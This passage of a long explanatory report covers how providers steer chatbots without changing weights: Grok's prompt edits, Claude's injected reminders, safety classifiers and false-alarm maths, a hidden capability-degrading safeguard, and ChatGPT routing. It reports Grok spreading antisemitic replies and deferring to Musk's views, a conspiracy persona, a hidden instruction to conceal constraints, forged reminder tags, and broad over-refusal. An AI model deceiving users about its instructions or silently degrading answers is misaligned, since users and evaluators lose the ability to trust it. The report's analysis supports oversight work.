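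Musk was explaining why rewording the prompt did not give him the behavior he wanted. How much an instruction changes a model's answers depends on the model's weights, and a model trained on a lot of extremist text has more of it to reproduce. Ian Bicking, a programmer whom Willison quotes, argued that a tweak to the system prompt could not push other companies' models into racism or Nazism, so blaming the prompt was "very credulous". Willison replied that even if the prompt had unlocked the behavior, that would suggest a looser approach to safety at xAI. Bicking's comparison is plausible, but he cited no test of it. One possible test is to give models from several companies Grok's old instructions and the same X threads, then count the antisemitic replies.

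The model's weights are therefore part of the explanation for how bad the replies were, even if xAI is right about what triggered them. Deleting the old instructions ended the episode but did not change the weights, so the model might respond just as badly to similar instructions.

### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, and users soon noticed that it looked up Musk's views before answering some political questions. Asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and used them as a source. Willison and several others reproduced this. The log of Grok's searches and reasoning made it visible, just as the displayed reasoning had exposed the February instruction.

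This time, no instruction in the system prompt explained why Grok 4 searched for Musk's views. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the prompt asked for sources representing all parties on contentious topics. Willison's explanation was that Grok can identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, and so treats his opinions as a guide to its own. When users asked whom "one" should support instead of "you", Grok gave a longer answer that compared a range of sources. It also did not search for Musk's views when asked about the best type of mango.

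AFP found that Grok cited Musk on certain questions but not in most cases. When the agency asked about the New York mayoral election, Grok checked the polls and then Musk's posts. It noted that his latest posts did not mention the race, but still judged one candidate's proposals against Musk's "vision".

By July 13, xAI had acknowledged in a comment added to the prompt that taking opinions from the company's public statements was not the desired policy and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". On July 15 the company explained, much as Willison had, that when someone asked "What do you think?", Grok 4 generated reasoning that an AI has no opinions and that xAI had made it, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said. xAI added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or "past Grok".

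A second edit that day dealt with an aftereffect of July 8. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found the viral "MechaHitler" posts and gave that as its name. The edit added instructions not to trust outside sources about Grok's own identity and to avoid searching in such cases. Someone later added "even when asked". Removing the old instructions on July 8 could not prevent the problem because the name came from posts about an earlier Grok, and had never been in xAI's prompts.

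xAI described both edits as temporary measures while it prepared a change to the model's weights. The company did not publish figures on how often Grok 4 looked up Musk's views before and after it added the new line, so its statement that it had mitigated the problem can't be checked against data.

### The New York Times replay

Because the prompts were public, The New York Times could test Grok with system prompts that xAI had used on X at different dates. Its reporters supplied one of these prompts before each run, then asked Grok 41 political questions through xAI's API. The questions were written by NORC, a survey research organization at the University of Chicago. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* gives the fullest account of the method. According to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025), the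 Times analyzed thousands of responses.

For example, Grok was asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. It declined to answer "without neutral statistics" under the May 16 prompt, but under the July 6 prompt, which permitted politically incorrect claims, it said the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

xAI's first update after the antisemitic posts shifted Grok's answers markedly to the left, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*, but the trend reversed within days. On July 11, xAI told Grok to be more independent and not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". On July 8, Grok had answered that the number of genders was "potentially infinite". By July 11, it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two. On July 15, xAI returned to an earlier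 prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

By July 11 the edits had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the 41 questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData. An average would have hidden these opposing shifts. For example, if 22 answers moved one point to the right, 14 moved one point to the left and five stayed the same, the average shift would be only about 0.2 points to the right, although 36 answers had changed.

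Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the Times that Grok is "not that easy to control" and that its answers criticize Musk every day. The leftward shifts support his claim about control, since the July prompts contained no instruction to express more progressive views on abortion. But the replay does not show why the shifts occurred. An instruction to distrust the media might affect answers to economic and social questions differently because of what the model learned about each in training.

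The Times also tested "Unprompted Grok", The Decoder's name for a version that xAI sells to businesses without these editorial instructions. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral, and similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This is the best evidence that the X bot's slant came from its prompt. However, "neutral" here is relative to other chatbots. eWeek notes that the Times cited studies in which ChatGPT and Gemini lean left on political questions, so Grok without the prompt may do the same.

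The strength of the method is that it changes only the system prompt s. Let a(q, s) be the average position of Grok's answers to question q under prompt s, on a scale from left to right. The effect of replacing the May prompt with the July 11 prompt is then

Δ(q) = a(q, s_July 11) − a(q, s_May 16)

If the same model weights are used with both prompts, only the prompt can cause a consistent difference in the answers. Daily news coverage of Grok could not separate the effects of the prompt from those of the model, because Grok 4 came out between the May and July 11 prompts.

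For the same reason, the replay cannot reconstruct what people on X saw. A question sent through the API comes without the thread above it, and xAI blamed the July 8 posts partly on the bot copying such threads. xAI also blamed lines in the system prompt, but those lines were missing from the published prompts, so a replay would leave them out. The published record also begins in mid-May, after the February and May edits.

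The replay also cannot show who ordered an edit or why, so the Times relied on timing for that. Grok once named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization, and Musk called this an "idiotic response" and promised to correct it. By the next morning Grok was naming low fertility rates, a subject Musk often raises. The sequence strongly suggests that someone at xAI acted on his complaint, but an edit to the prompt, new search results or chance could each change an answer overnight.

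### Later changes

Another update to Grok's prompts may have caused the jump in the web app's scores for pseudo-science in late 2025. Grok's website also accidentally exposed the prompts for some of its personas. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes a romantic anime character, a doctor, a therapist, and a persona meant to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world. xAI had said the instructions in the February and May episodes were the work of someone acting without approval. The conspiracy persona, however, was a product feature, and its prompt was intended to give false claims to users who chose it.

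In 2026 the company released the code of its coding agent, Grok Build, including the system prompts for the main agent and the subagents it hands parts of a job to. When Willison examined the release, the code was in a single upload with no earlier versions, so readers could see the current instructions but not how they had changed.

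## Instructions that providers add during a conversation

Some providers deliberately add text to the model's input during a conversation. Users usually find out only when the answers change or the model mentions the added text. By contrast, the old instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's July posts entered the bot's input by accident.

### Trigger, position and label

An injected instruction needs a trigger. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the prompt its apps have used with that model since November 9, tells Claude that reminders may arrive "when a classifier fires or another condition is met". The trigger can be as simple as the length of the conversation, or it can depend on another model's judgment. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) studies how simulated characters lose their personality. In one of its experimental conditions, an observer rates the character's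 recent behavior and a second model writes a correction.

The software could put the new text in the system prompt, but this takes much more computation. Hosts store the model's processing of the start of a conversation and reuse it while that start stays identical, which is called caching. According to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*, the stored text begins with the tool descriptions, followed by the system prompt and then the messages. A 500-token reminder at the end of a 50,000-token conversation adds only 500 tokens of new processing, whereas putting it in the system prompt means the host must process nearly everything again.

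Providers tend to add instructions near the end of the conversation, inside the user's message, after a tool's output or as a separate system message. In a user's message, often only a pair of tags (labels in angle brackets) separates the provider's words from the user's, and anyone can type a tag. To counter forged reminders, Anthropic tells Claude that the company will never send one that loosens Claude's restrictions. This guards against the forgeries people have most reason to attempt, but it does not give Claude a way to verify who wrote a tag.

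According to *Evolution of Claude system prompts*, this part of the prompt stayed the same from its introduction through Claude Opus 4.7. The Anthropic prompt for Opus 4.7, from April 2026, instructed Claude to be cautious about tagged text if it encouraged Claude to act against its values. The November prompt extends this caution to all tagged text, "especially" text of that kind. Real reminders also appear as tagged text in the user's message, so the broader warning could lead Claude to discount them too.

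### The long-conversation reminder

By September 2025, people who had long conversations in Claude's apps were complaining that its tone changed partway through. Fitzgerald, in *The Long Conversation Problem*, reproduces the text of a reminder that users could see in Claude's displayed reasoning. It told Claude never to open with praise, to evaluate ideas critically, to give honest feedback and to watch for signs of mania or psychosis. Fitzgerald describes Claude shifting from collaborator to critic, and quotes a user whose long conversations all turned into discussions of the reminder.

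He writes that the reminder told Claude to treat long conversations as inherently suspicious, but none of the sentences he quotes does so. Codependent AI's *The truth about long conversation reminders*, written partly in the voice of a user's AI companion, describes a night in early September when Claude dropped its role and suggested professional help. It names the model as Sonnet 4.5, but that model's identifier is dated September 29, so either the date or the model is wrong. Neither account measures how often Claude's tone changed, or by how much.

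Anthropic's published prompts help explain what users saw. The system prompt for Claude Opus 4.1 also contained the sentences Fitzgerald quotes, so for that model the reminder repeated standing instructions. But that prompt didn't mention that Anthropic might add text to a user's message, so the model had little reason to attribute the reminder to anyone but the user. The prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 explained that Anthropic adds reminders to the end of the person's message because Claude "may forget its instructions over long conversations", and that Claude should follow the reminders if they are relevant.

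Sonnet 4.5's prompt no longer contained the lines about flattery and critical evaluation. Breunig (2025), in *Claude's System Prompt Changes Reveal Anthropic's Priorities*, had interpreted the flattery line as a quick fix that Anthropic added to Claude 4's prompt after OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o. If the reminder kept its earlier wording when Sonnet 4.5 came out, it gave that model new rules mid-conversation. One would then expect the model's tone to change, even if it had lost none of the earlier context.

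Codependent AI repeats a claim that Anthropic softened the reminder after a petition in late 2025, but cites no statement from the company. Changes to the published prompts are easier to confirm. By April 2026, Anthropic had added a statement that reasonable disagreement with Claude does not count as detachment from reality. By November it had told Claude to raise concerns kindly, without auditing the conversation. Both changes address users' complaints, though Anthropic has not linked the edits to the reminder.

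The prompts now also list six reminders and warnings: image_reminder, cyber_warning, system_warning, ethics_reminder, ip_reminder and long_conversation_reminder. They explain only long_conversation_reminder and do not include the text of any of the six.

### Do the reasons hold up?

Some evidence supports Anthropic's claim that instructions fade. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent with an instruction in its system prompt to run tests after every edit. Late in a long session, the agent stops running them, even though the instruction is still in its context. Repeating instructions helped in the formatting experiments described earlier, but those did not involve long conversations.

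This evidence supports repeating rules that are already in the system prompt, but not introducing new ones and calling them reminders. The designers of that coding agent used reminders only to reinforce existing instructions.

Providers may also add reminders because some risks appear late in a conversation. The Opus 5 prompt includes instructions to watch for mental health problems that "might only become clear as a conversation develops", and to judge weapons requests by the conversation as a whole. Both are good reasons to check again later, but length alone is a poor trigger. If one long conversation in a hundred involves someone who is losing touch with reality, a reminder triggered by length also appears in the other 99. A classifier could reduce that number, but it would miss some people who need help.

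Users also blame the long-conversation reminder when Claude tells them to go to sleep, but this habit may have another cause. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, found hundreds of people on Reddit who reported it, going back months. The website Noqta (2026) attributes it to the reminder and to the wellbeing section of the system prompt, but tested neither. It also quotes Sam McAllister of Anthropic, who called the habit "a bit of a character tic" and hoped to fix it in future models, which suggests a cause in the weights. If Claude also tells people to sleep through the API, where Anthropic's app prompt is absent, the reminder is not the whole explanation.

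### Reminders in coding agents

Harnesses add far more text than chat apps do. Y-Agent's *Transparency & Trust*, an outside analysis of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, describes reminder tags that the software adds to the conversation without showing the user. Y-Agent's *Context Compaction* counts 50 kinds of such additions, which supply changing information without altering the cached prompt.

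In April 2026, *What Anthropic Did This Time* (Dustin, 2026) relayed user reports that an added warning about remaining tokens made Claude stop work early. Anthropic's documentation suggests telling the model when its token budget is running low, so it is plausible that Claude received such a warning, but the reports do not establish that it caused the early stops.

Developers disagree about whether reminders work better as user messages or system messages. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* reports that in early experiments, the agent complied noticeably more often when reminders arrived as user messages. Anthropic recommends system messages for instructions that must hold even if the user asks for something else. Willison noted that Anthropic's API began accepting system messages mid-conversation in May 2026, with Claude Opus 4.8. According to AWS's *Mid-conversation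 system messages*, the model does not repeat these messages in its response, so app users may see their effect without knowing they exist.

A system message can also fail because the model treats it as untrusted text. Anthropic trains Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 to resist malicious instructions hidden in tool output, so they may ignore a system message placed right after such output. If the message relays something the user typed while Claude was working, Anthropic advises developers to put those words in the user's turn. It also recommends stating facts, such as how many tokens remain, rather than giving orders, because Claude resists orders that seem to work against the user.

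Repeated reminders also accumulate. A 100-token reminder after each of 50 tool results adds 5,000 tokens to the conversation. In August 2026 Anthropic introduced system messages that last for one turn. They remain in the conversation record, but the model stops receiving them once the next user message or tool result arrives.

An agent can follow a reminder and still fail at its task. *OPRD* (2026), which adds reminders after a tool result reveals a problem, therefore records separately whether the agent followed the reminder and whether its code passed the tests. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Renor (2026) tested a harness that showed a subagent's latest finding again to a small Gemma 4 model. The model solved 47 of 98 coding tasks with this reminder and 48 without it.

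The reminder came out ahead by 29 to 25 on the first 48 tasks, but behind by 23 to 18 on the next 50. Running the same task twice changed the outcome about one time in five, so one bad session after a reminder is little evidence that the reminder caused it. Renor tested only one model and one kind of reminder, so his result does not rule out larger effects with others.

### Safety text in API requests

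A model called through an API may receive text that the developer did not send. In 2024, users of Anthropic's API reported on Reddit and other forums that requests from some flagged accounts carried an extra instruction for Claude to answer ethically, avoid sexual content and not mention the constraint. They found it by asking Claude to repeat its input. The wording matched across accounts, which makes it less likely that Claude invented it.

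Anthropic wrote in *Building safeguards for Claude*, an August 2025 post, that when a classifier detects a possible attempt to produce spam or malware, the company can automatically add instructions to Claude's system prompt. The post doesn't give the wording of these instructions or any measurement of their effect on harmless requests.

If Claude follows an instruction not to mention a constraint, it may falsely tell a developer who asks that nothing was added. Even without such an instruction, a model's account of its own instructions can be wrong, as Grok's conflicting answers showed.

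### Rewritten image prompts

In many image generators, software or a chat model rewrites the user's request before the image model receives it. In July 2022, OpenAI announced a change to its image generator DALL·E 2 for prompts that mentioned a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In its internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. OpenAI did not explain the method, but users inferred it by asking for a person holding a sign without specifying the sign's text. Some of the signs read "black" or "female", which suggested that the software was adding such words to the end of prompts.

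Google's Gemini had the best-known failure of this kind. In February 2024, users who asked for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 or America's founding fathers got images that included people of color. Some users also got Gemini to show expanded prompts containing ethnic terms the users had not written. Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people on February 22. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, wrote that Google's tuning to show a range of people had "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He did not mention rewritten prompts, so the evidence for them comes from users' reports and Gemini's own output.

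In August 2024, Google began letting people generate images of people again, starting with paying users, through a new image model, Imagen 3. OpenAI's API for DALL·E 3, by contrast, returned the rewritten prompt along with the image, so developers could compare it with their original.

### Memory

Stored memories are also injected text, but they usually contain facts about the user rather than instructions. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a survey of users' views on system prompts, quotes a line from Grok 3's prompt telling the model it has details of the user's earlier conversations. Claude's first memory feature was more limited. In *Claude Memory*, Willison (2025) reports that it began each conversation with no information from past chats and searched them only when the user asked. By April 2026, Claude's apps also had a setting to generate memory from chat history. In *Claude’s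 new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1, when questioned, listed memory notes among the blocks that follow its core prompt.

Memory can affect answers that have nothing to do with the stored fact. In May 2025, Willison asked ChatGPT to dress his dog in a pelican costume, and it drew on his earlier chats to add a sign for Half Moon Bay, where he lives. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examines a less visible version of the problem. A simulated user mentions a personal habit in casual chat, the software stores the conversation, and the researchers check whether the stored conversation later changes the settings an agent chooses for a professional task.

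According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude itself writes notes about a user's role, expertise and preferences, and the software loads them into later sessions. Users can turn this feature off. A mistaken note can affect every session that loads it until the user or Claude corrects or deletes it.

Agents may hardly use memory unless the harness adds text to the conversation. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), coding agents wrote at most one note across five runs, although their instruction files mentioned memory 32 times. When the harness added existing notes to the conversation, the agents began searching their memory within seconds. All 12 graded runs passed their tests, so the added text did no visible harm, but 12 runs are too few to detect a small effect.

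## Filters and content policies applied outside the model

Unlike injected text, a filter can change what the user gets without changing what the model reads. It can block a request before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user. A safety classifier can flag dangerous requests that a list of banned words would miss because they contain none of those words.

### From a written policy to a blocked answer

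To build a classifier, developers first write a policy that separates allowed requests from forbidden ones. People or language models then write example requests and answers and label each one according to the policy. Training on these examples produces the classifier's own weights. A score that reaches a set threshold can trigger a block, a warning, a switch to another model or just a record for later review.

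An input classifier scores the request before the main model processes it. An output classifier scores the answer, which may reveal a danger that was not apparent from the request. Some software scores the answer as the model generates it, so users may see text appear and then vanish, as has happened in DeepSeek's app with questions about Chinese politics.

The provider can edit each of these parts without changing the main model. Suppose a nurse asks an assistant how long norovirus survives on a door handle. The classifier scores the question 0.6, above the threshold of 0.5, so a weaker model answers. The flag is a mistake, because the policy forbids help with spreading disease but allows infection control. Retraining the classifier on more questions from hospitals might lower the score to 0.2. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would let the question through without retraining. If the provider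 instead changed the action from switching models to refusing, the nurse would get no answer.

A provider could also rewrite the policy to forbid every question about how germs survive. A nurse whose question was wrongly flagged before would see the same result, but the flag would no longer be a mistake. New policy text doesn't affect a trained classifier until someone makes new examples and trains it on them. Some classifiers are language models that receive the policy with each request, so edits to the policy take effect immediately.

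### Why a small error rate produces many false alarms

Two rates describe how well a classifier works. The false-positive rate f is the share of harmless requests that it flags, and the catch rate t is the share of harmful requests that it flags. If H of N requests are harmful, then

harmless requests flagged = f × (N − H)

harmful requests caught = t × H

Harmful requests are usually rare, so even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than catches. In an invented example, a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 500 are harmful. The provider revises its classifier, which cuts the false-positive rate from 2% to 0.3% and the catch rate from 99% to 97%.

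| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests flagged | 19,990 | about 3,000 |
| Harmful requests caught | 495 | 485 |
| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 15 |
| Share of flagged requests that are harmful | 2.4% | 13.9% |

Users will notice the improvement when the total number of flags falls by 83%, but they will not notice that three times as many harmful requests get through. A provider that announced only "83% fewer interventions" would be accurate but would omit the increase in harmful requests.

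The revision spares about 17,000 harmless requests but lets through ten more harmful ones, so it is an improvement if one missed request does less than about 1,700 times the damage of one false alarm. A filter against crude jokes would easily meet that condition, but a filter against help with biological weapons might not, because a single miss could be catastrophic.

Raising the threshold on an existing classifier reduces false alarms, but the classifier usually also misses more of the content it is meant to catch. Training it on better examples can reduce false alarms without missing more of that content. To an outside observer, both changes look like fewer interventions.

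### Claude Fable 5's biology classifier

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), they have the same weights. Fable 5 is the public version, with extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model, and work on building frontier AI. Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. The two names therefore distinguish sets of filters applied to the same weights, and a developer who asks both models about virology will get different answers.

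Fable 5's biology classifier was very broad at first. The newsletter Understanding AI asked the model "What is protein?" the day after launch, and the question triggered a switch to a weaker model. The same question got a normal answer by the time the newsletter published *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic may have adjusted the classifier in between, though asking one question twice isn't enough to establish that.

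Independent testers measured the effect on a larger scale. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, saw Fable 5 fall back on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic initially reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. These figures are compatible because most people don't ask about biology, but a biologist asking about their field would be affected far more often than the average user.

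Anthropic wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) that it "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked". Its tests had indicated that the model could give a malicious actor capabilities available nowhere else. Harmful and useful work in biology can also look alike. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic estimated that waiting to train a classifier that could separate such cases precisely would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

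Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's policy, which it calls a constitution, to describe harmless uses in detail. (Anthropic also uses that word for the document that sets out Claude's values.) It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, then retrained the classifier on new data made from the revised rules. Finally, it checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" for harmful content and for research with both good and bad uses.

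In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products, though the drop may have varied between products because people use them for different things. Anthropic expected the largest change in everyday questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolbook biology, and expected clinicians to get more help too. Requests to Fable 5 about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered fallbacks, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use the model for their work. The classifier also still blocked some requests that were very probably harmless, as a safety margin.

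Anthropic reported the 85% figure itself and published no catch rate with it. If the new classifier still flags everything the old one flagged correctly, at least 85% of the earlier fallbacks came from requests that Anthropic now considers harmless. If it misses some of the requests the old one flagged correctly, as in the invented example, part of the drop came from letting dangerous requests through. The word "generally" is the only indication of how large that part is, and outsiders can't easily check, because testing a catch rate requires a collection of dangerous requests and a reliable way to label them.

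### When the policy itself moves

The cybersecurity classifier became stricter before it became more lenient. It already fired often at launch, and 20.9% of Fable 5's trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a public benchmark of command-line tasks, hit a safety refusal. After an interruption that summer, Anthropic restored access to the model with a new classifier that flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A programmer who used Fable 5 before and after the interruption could reasonably have concluded that the model had got worse at debugging.

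In September, with the release of Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Part of the reason, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, is that users may now have the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write the code to exploit them. Some requests that were once correctly flagged are therefore now permitted. A false-positive rate depends on what the policy counts as harmful, so a provider can lower it by changing the policy as well as by improving the classifier. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the reduction came from each.

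Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that interventions per session fell by roughly 60% for some users with the same release. This is a different measure, since interventions include correct ones. Axios also gives an 85% reduction for medical and biology questions, which probably refers to the August revision and not to a further cut, since the figures match. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions.

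The rules can also depend on who is asking. By November 2026, teams whose legitimate work the filters disrupted could apply for adjusted safeguards through verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a later version. The same request can therefore be treated differently when it comes from someone at a verified laboratory.

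### The safeguard users could not see

In Anthropic's apps, users saw a notice when a classifier had sent their request to another model. By default, the API blocked the request and returned a reason. The exception at launch was the safeguard against "frontier LLM development", which covered work such as building the systems that train large models or designing chips for them. Under the system card's original wording, which Willison (2026) preserved, this safeguard would "not be visible to the user", and Fable 5 would keep answering, but less effectively.

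Anthropic named three possible methods: modifying the prompt, using steering vectors, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Steering vectors are numbers added to the model's internal activations, as in the experiment on Llama by Balp-Straffon and colleagues. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of extra or existing weights and leaves the rest unchanged. With this method, even the weights θ could differ between two requests to Fable 5, and users could not tell from the answer.

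The company estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If 0.1% of organizations sent all the affected requests, and each sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would get a weakened answer. AI developers probably send more traffic than average, which would lower that share.

According to Fortune (2026), the critics' main objection was that a tool should either do what the user asks or make clear that it won't. Researchers also worried about measurement. Artificial Analysis and Vals AI could count Fable 5's visible fallbacks, and Vals AI could publish one score that included them and another that treated them as failures. If the weakening had been hidden, evaluators could not have done either, and they could not have told whether a low score on an AI-research task reflected the model's ability or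 the safeguard.

Anthropic backed down late on June 10. In the statement that Willison quotes, it promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason for each refusal. It called the hidden version "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. It explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, whereas an invisible one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. The reasoning is plausible, and the biology classifier illustrates the drawback of a visible safeguard. But a narrow hidden safeguard leaves the few people it wrongly affects with no way to find out or complain.

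Anthropic also replaced the description of the safeguard in the system card, according to a changelog entry of June 11. The section on the model's welfare still notes that the initial version "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and reports that early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures. The hidden safeguard was live at launch, so some users may have received weakened answers for at least a day.

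Willison believed Anthropic had never before announced a silent intervention of this kind. The closest precedent was text that Anthropic could add to Claude's system prompt when a classifier detected possible spam or malware. Anthropic used that text to prevent harmful answers, whereas the 2026 safeguard produced lower-quality answers that looked normal.

### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

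Fable 5's users mostly lost time or got a worse answer, but a content policy change can do more harm when people are attached to the product. Replika is an AI companion app, and about half of its users treat their companion as a romantic partner. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. It gave Replika 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue.

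Replika strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a feature for paying subscribers, for users everywhere. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that companions that had returned sexual advances now replied "let's change the subject", and that users did not know why or how long this would last. On Reddit, some wrote of heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On March 24, the company let people who had signed up before February 1 restore their old companions, so the content rules then depended on when a user had joined.

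The stock reply suggests a filter, since a retrained model would probably have varied its wording. De Freitas and colleagues also say the company might have adjusted its filters several times after the first update. They don't establish whether the company also changed the model's weights.

To measure the effect on users, they compared posts in Replika's online community before and after the removal. They found reactions typical of losing a partner, including mourning and worse mental health. Earlier studies had not ruled out that people already in distress were more likely to use such apps. Comparing the same community before and after a sudden change largely answers that objection, but it doesn't show what share of all users suffered, because people who were content with the change had less reason to post.

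A survey in the same paper helps explain the strength of the reaction. The researchers asked 101 Replika users, recruited on Reddit, to rate their Replika alongside a close friend, a relative, a colleague, a favorite app and others. Active users felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend. Reddit's Replika forums attract devoted users, and the researchers do not claim that the sample represents the general population.

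De Freitas and colleagues attribute the distress to "identity discontinuity", the feeling that the companion is no longer the same individual. People judge whether someone is the same mainly by personality and moral character, so a companion that turns cold may seem like a stranger even if it remembers everything. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) cites later work by De Freitas and colleagues on the Replika removal and the launch of GPT-5. Some users experienced each change as the loss of a relationship, although Replika had removed a feature and OpenAI had replaced a model. The same paper cites a 2026 study of 30 disruptions across companion apps, which found immediate increases in expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts on Reddit.

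### Limits on Grok's image editing

Around the turn of 2026, X users were asking the @grok account to edit photographs of real people, mostly women and in some cases minors, so that they appeared undressed or in bikinis, and the account posted the results publicly. The edits put the people in the photographs at risk, whereas Replika's critics had objected to what the app showed its own users.

On January 9, 2026, xAI restricted the account's image generation and editing to paying subscribers. The content rules did not change, so the restriction did not protect people in photographs from edits by subscribers. On January 14, X announced that the account would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. It also announced location-based blocks where such images are illegal, so the same request could succeed in one country and fail in another.

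X described the new limits only as technological measures, so outsiders could not tell whether xAI had added a classifier, lowered a threshold, edited a prompt or retrained the image model.

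## Switching a request to a different model

One use of routing is to send a flagged request to another model instead of blocking it. The routing rule may be a simple condition, such as a usage limit, or a small trained model that reads each message and chooses which model answers. In both cases, one name in the menu can refer to several sets of weights.

The quality users get under such a name depends on the rule as well as the models. In an invented example, one name covers a fast model that solves 60% of hard problems and a slow model that solves 90%. If the router sends a share ρ of the hard problems, chosen at random, to the slow model, the success rate under that name is

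0.9ρ + 0.6(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.8, the rate is 84%. If the provider lowers ρ to 0.5 to save money, the rate falls to 75%, although neither model's weights have changed.

### The GPT-5 router

The router that came with GPT-5 in August 2025 chose between a fast model and a reasoning model, as described earlier. OpenAI also trained it on which answers users preferred and on measured correctness.

Many users had assumed that GPT-5 was one new model. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reports that they objected to losing control over which model answered and to losing older models they had grown attached to. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for some paying users and said it had fixed faults in the routing. It also let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes, so they could bypass the router. According to The Decoder, ChatGPT still moved anyone who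 sent more than 3,000 messages a week in Thinking mode to a smaller version. Some users suspected that OpenAI used the router to steer expensive requests to cheap models, but testing that would require figures on how the router divided requests among models.

Routing has practical advantages. Robert Nishihara, a cofounder of the AI company Anyscale, told Goldman that a provider can upgrade one model in a routing system without disturbing the rest. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, added that routing lets providers keep using older models they have already paid to train. But each time a provider replaces one of the models, it changes what the system's name refers to.

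### Safety routing in ChatGPT

In September 2025, OpenAI also began to send some sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a reasoning model. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), which OpenAI posted on September 2, said this would happen "regardless of which model a person first selected" and gave the example of a user showing signs of acute distress. OpenAI's tests had indicated that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

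Later that month, people who had selected GPT-4o noticed that some answers came from another model. The Decoder reports that one user documented the switch and others confirmed it. The users identified a model called "gpt-5-chat-safety", which also received harmless messages with emotional or personal content. Questions about the model's persona or self-awareness triggered the switch too. A second model, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", seemed to handle requests that might involve something illegal. These names and triggers come from users' tests, and OpenAI's statements don't confirm them.

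Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded that OpenAI was testing a safety router for "sensitive and emotional topics", a broader category than acute distress (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said the router handled each message separately, any switch away from the selected model was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

Paying users objected to getting a different model from the one they had chosen. Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that they could not turn the routing off and had little indication of when it happened. One called the model menu "basically UI theater". Others wanted OpenAI to separate protection for children from restrictions on adults.

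OpenAI had a serious reason for overriding users' choice of model. Some people had become strongly attached to GPT-4o, which had endorsed users' doubts and anger after an update that April. A user in crisis may prefer the model that agrees with them, so a safeguard they could switch off might fail the people who most needed it. This argument supports rerouting messages that show acute distress. It is much weaker for ordinary emotional messages, and it doesn't explain why OpenAI showed users no notice.

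### What OpenAI changed afterwards

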